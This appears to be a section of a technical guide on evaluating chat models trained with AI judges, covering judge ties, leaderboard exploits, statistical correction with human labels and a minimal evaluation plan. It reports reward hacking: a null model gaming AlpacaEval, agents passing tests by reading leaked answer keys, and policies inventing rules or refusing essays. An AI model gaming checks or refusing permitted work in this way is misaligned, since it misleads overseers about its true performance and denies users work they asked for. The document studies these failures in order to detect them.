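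Choosing the judge's favourite from each group of four responses achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. The judge, GPT-5, picked the best response 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of the problem came from ties, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt an identical score in 67% of comparisons. If four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, a random choice has an average quality of 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best response.

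Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses side by side recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The second figure is inflated because 500 of those pairs were easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful response. The gains were less consistent when Landesberg applied stricter tests with four responses. The study used a fixed judge to choose among finished responses and didn't train any policies. Direct comparison may be less safe in training, where Kenton and colleagues found that policies exploited a pairwise judge faster.

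Picking a winner from a group is also harder than judging one pair. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of research agents, which are AI systems that gather evidence over many steps. Judges were less accurate when they had to find the one sound attempt among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with just one. The drop was largest when the judge had to follow each agent's whole process. A developer who plans to use best-of-n or GRPO should therefore test a judge on groups of responses to the same prompt.

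Some newer benchmarks report several scores instead of a single accuracy figure. In an example from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model scored a short, correct answer about mitochondria above a long, inaccurate one, but the scores don't show whether it was rewarding accuracy or brevity. The paper's benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, the researchers train a simple classifier on the reward model's internal features, without changing the reward model, and measure how well the classifier predicts human ratings.

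Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness reveal weaknesses that an average would hide. UltraRM-13B, for example, scored 74.5% on helpfulness but only 54.5% on telling harmful responses from harmless ones, where an ordinary Llama 2 chat model of the same size scored 78.1%. Huo and colleagues report that MRMBench results correlate strongly with the quality of policies trained with PPO.

However, the classifiers don't show how a reward model's score uses the information they detect. A reward model could represent verbosity accurately and still reward it. The test responses also come from existing datasets, so they don't include the unusual responses that a policy might learn to write to exploit this particular reward model.

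### Automatic leaderboards

Public leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test the policy instead of the judge. An AI judge compares each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily this score can become meaningless. A "null model" that gave the same response to every prompt, designed to confuse the judge about the format of the comparison, achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, even after the benchmark's correction for length.

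Anyone who read a few outputs would notice a null model, and a developer can block a known trick, but resisting that trick isn't enough. Liu and colleagues' policy succeeded with invented rules on the second version of Arena-Hard, which uses a newer judge, GPT-4.1. That exploit emerged in ordinary training against a different judge, so a developer could submit such a model to a leaderboard without intending to cheat.

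The baseline also affects the results. According to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), changing the baseline altered a leaderboard's correlation with human judgements by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. That was as large as the effect of changing the judge, and often larger. A middling baseline works best, because when the baseline beats or loses to nearly every model, most comparisons reveal little about which model is better.

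A leaderboard score is most useful for comparing models that nobody has optimised against a judge similar to the leaderboard's. For a model trained with AI feedback, the score has the same weakness as one from a held-out judge, and developers can't choose a leaderboard judge that differs from the one they used in training.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Maths problems, exam questions and software tests avoid the circularity because an answer key or a program determines what is correct. They can show that training has damaged a model's abilities, as when GSM8K accuracy collapsed in training with several of the AI judges discussed earlier. They are also easy to run, and 1,000 questions are enough to measure an accuracy near 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points.

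An exact checker still needs protection from the system it tests. Wahi describes AI agents that passed 100% of their tests by reading answer keys left in their working environment, though their true pass rate was 68%. In another case, a fault flipped some correct answers in the key, and the optimiser deleted sound rules from the model's instructions to match the wrong answers. Developers should keep the answer key out of the model's reach and have someone recheck the key when a model disagrees with it.

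Evidence that results on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended writing is indirect and mixed. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics improved results on both kinds of task, but in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, imitating example responses made medical answers more appropriate while lowering exam accuracy.

Many exploits, such as flattery, padding and unjustified refusals, don't affect whether a final answer matches a key. A model might solve equations as well as before and still refuse to write essays because of a rule it has made up. Good results on checkable tasks rule out some kinds of damage, but a developer needs people to judge the quality of open-ended responses.

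### Extending a small human sample

Measuring a win rate near 50% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about $0.25 \times (1.96/0.03)^2 \approx 1{,}070$ human comparisons. Prediction-powered inference reduces that number by combining a small human sample with many AI labels. Like debiased DPO, it uses the human sample to estimate the judge's bias and then subtracts it.

Suppose an AI judge labels $N$ comparisons between the trained policy and the starting model, and people and the judge both label another $n$. Let $s$ be 1 if people prefer the trained policy and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde s$ be the judge's verdict on the same comparison. The estimate of the true win rate is

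$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_j - \tilde s_j\big)$$

For example, the judge might prefer the trained policy in 64% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 550 comparisons, the judge prefers it 63% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The judge's bias is about 8 points, so the corrected win rate is 64 − 8 = 56%.

The correction adds noise of its own. If the two kinds of label vary equally, this simple version beats the human sample alone only when their correlation $\rho$ is above 0.5. A refinement called power tuning solves this by averaging the corrected estimate with the plain human one:

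$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\hat\theta + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}$$

A useless judge gets a weight of zero, so AI labels can't make the estimate worse except through small errors in estimating the weight. If the correlation in the example is 0.7, $\lambda$ is about 0.68 and the final estimate is 55.7%, plus or minus 3 points. The policy has improved, but the judge's 64% greatly overstates the gain.

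With unlimited AI labels, the number of human labels needed for the same precision is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and AI labels. If wins and losses are equally common for both people and the judge, $\rho = 2a - 1$, where $a$ is the rate at which they agree.

| Agreement between judge and people | Correlation | Human labels for a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|
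| 50% | 0 | 1,070 |
| 68% | 0.37 | 920 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 800 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 540 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 200 |

The best judges in Norman and colleagues' tests reached 85% agreement on MT-Bench, but other data can be much harder. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) estimated the win rate of an older GPT-4 model and found that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences on only 68% of comparisons. At that rate, AI labels would save about 14% of the human work. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, and using those predictions to filter the AI labels.

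*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of the method also assume developers choose comparisons without looking at earlier results. A developer who keeps sending people the closest comparisons needs a newer version that allows for this. The human labels must cover the policy under test, because a bias estimate from an earlier checkpoint may no longer apply.

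The method is useful against circularity because the human sample shows when the judge overrates the trained policy, even if every available judge shares the mistake.

### Why AI labels can't replace most of the human ones

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no better at its task than the model under test, AI labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. This limit holds for any unbiased way of combining AI and human labels, however many AI labels are available.

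In this setting, each response has a true score of 1 or 0, such as right or wrong. The model's average true score is $b$, and the judge's verdict matches the true score a fraction $A$ of the time. "No better" means that $A$ is at least one half but no higher than $b$. For yes-or-no questions, this means the judge is no more accurate than the model.

The first part of the proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that the power-tuned estimator is the best possible in this setting. The number of human labels can therefore fall by a factor of at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$. The second part shows that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half.

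Intuitively, a strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge is not much help unless it finds them. If the model is wrong on 10% of questions and the judge is wrong on at least 10%, the judge makes at least as many errors as it is supposed to find.

To make this precise, replace each verdict with $c$, the probability that the response is truly correct given that verdict. This can't lower the squared correlation with the truth. The average squared error of $c$ is $E = \mathbb{E}[c(1-c)]$, and the probability that a random verdict drawn according to $c$ matches the truth is $\mathbb{E}[c^2+(1-c)^2] = 1-2E$. Dorner and colleagues show that this probability also can't exceed $b$, so $E$ is at least $(1-b)/2$. The variance of the true score is $b(1-b)$, and $\rho^2$ is the share of it that the judge explains:

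$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{E}{b(1-b)} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1}{2b} \;\le\; \frac12$$

The saving is therefore at most a factor of $2b$. This is 1.8 for a model with 90% accuracy and 1.4 for one with 70%, so only a nearly perfect model allows the full factor of two.

In tests on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the best possible saving was often well below a factor of two. It exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the saving slightly, bringing it just above two for Llama 3 70B as well.

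The theorem allows larger savings when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The theorem is also of little use for a win rate near 50%, because a judge with 85% agreement is then well above $b$. In that case the judge's agreement with people sets the limit, as in the table above. When GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, the possible saving came close to a factor of two for some of them but never reached it.

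Skipping the human labels altogether is much riskier. For example, a judge might answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, while two models answer all of those and some others correctly, for accuracies of 85% and 95%. Graded against the judge's answers, the less accurate model would score 95% and the more accurate one 85%, because the more accurate model disagrees with the judge more often. In a test with real models, Llama 3 70B was 79% accurate on MMLU, but as a judge it ranked the ten best models badly out of order. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but made random mistakes ranked them almost correctly.

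### Work that experts find hard to judge

All these methods assume that people can tell which response is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a task where that is difficult: choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5.

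At first the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading a proposal. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements the researchers were strongly confident in. Neither discussion nor selecting confident judgements was enough alone. Before discussion, agreement among strongly confident judgements was only 59%.

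The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and none of the others was clearly above chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably.

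Progress on other tasks doesn't guarantee better judgement of this kind. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

One cause of failure was that the models often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they and the researchers had been told not to. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which suggests that it did very badly on the 18 pairs that answered the same one. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. This matters for preference training, which always compares responses to the same prompt and so would depend on the kind of comparison that the models found harder. However, 18 pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

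Showing examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' written explanations suggest that they used the examples to find shortcuts, such as noticing which techniques a particular researcher liked.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule gave researchers about six minutes alone with each proposal and four more to discuss it. The labels therefore reflect informed first impressions, and a judge that disagreed with them might sometimes be right, but finding out would require carrying out the proposed research.

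For work like this, adding more raters who each judge alone may not help much. Having raters discuss cases produces better labels but takes longer. Keeping only the clear cases leaves out the close calls, where developers most want help.

### Checks that need no labels

A developer with no human labels can check whether a judge's verdicts are consistent. A judge shouldn't change its choice when two responses swap places, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *TASTE*, swapping the proposals shifted models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models that shifted more tended to be less accurate, so inconsistency is a useful warning about a judge.

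Consistency is much weaker evidence that a judge is good. A judge that always prefers the longer response passes both of those tests.

Other methods infer accuracy from agreement between judges. Suppose three judges each decide whether responses are good or bad, both kinds are equally common, and each judge is equally accurate on both. If the judges' mistakes are independent and judges 1 and 2 have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, their rate of agreement $a_{12}$ satisfies

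$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

Three judges give three such equations, one for each pair, which is enough to find all three accuracies without labels if the judges do better than chance. For example, if every pair agrees 58% of the time, each judge is 70% accurate.

The result depends entirely on the judges' mistakes being independent. If three judges with 70% accuracy share enough mistakes to agree 82% of the time, the calculation wrongly estimates each judge's accuracy at 90%. The results from Kohli and from Goel and colleagues count more strongly against independence than against any other assumption.

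Peer prediction uses a similar idea. It comes from research on rewarding people for honest answers that nobody can verify, and it rewards a report for how well it helps to predict someone else's report on the same item. Honest and careful reporting gets the highest reward if the truth is the only thing that connects the two reports. But if two judges both favour boastful responses, each one's verdict predicts the other's very well, and the method rewards the shared bias. Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone can't reveal a shared error applies here too.

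Wahi proposes a check that needs neither labels nor independent judges. It uses canary cases, which are tests that no honest system can pass, such as a question whose recorded answer is an arbitrary number. A correct response is evidence that the model has seen the answer key. Canary cases detect leaked answers but not flattery or padding.

### A minimal evaluation plan

The following plan is for a developer who trains a chat model on AI preferences and can afford several hundred human judgements.

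1. **Before training**, set aside prompts that nobody will use for training or for choosing checkpoints. Include about 1,000 questions with checkable answers and a few canary cases. Test the training judge on groups of the starting model's responses to the same prompt, and record how often it gives ties.
2. **During training**, follow the checkable questions and a held-out judge with different training data. Stop and read responses if either score falls while the reward rises. An agent that reads the training logs, like CHERRL's, can look for features that are spreading.
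3. **After choosing a checkpoint**, have people compare its responses with the starting model's on a random sample of the reserved prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. About 540 comparisons will give a 3-point margin if the judge agrees with people 85% of the time, and about 200 will give a 5-point margin. Have the judge label the same comparisons and about 10,000 more, then calculate the power-tuned estimate.
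4. **Compare the judge's bias before and after training.** This takes a second human sample, in which people compare the starting model with some fixed baseline. A bias that has grown by several points suggests that the policy has learned to exploit the judge, even if people still prefer the new model.
5. **Read about 300 of the policy's responses, chosen at random.** A fault that appears in 1% of responses has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in such a sample. Then read the responses with the highest rewards, where exploits are most likely, but keep them out of the win-rate estimate because they aren't a random sample.

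Lambert estimates that each human preference costs one to ten dollars. At that rate, the 540 comparisons in the third step would cost about $500 to $5,400, while the 10,000 AI labels would cost less than $100. For specialist work, some of that money is better spent on having fewer experts discuss each comparison. Human raters have biases too, so a developer should also report the win rate after correcting for response length.
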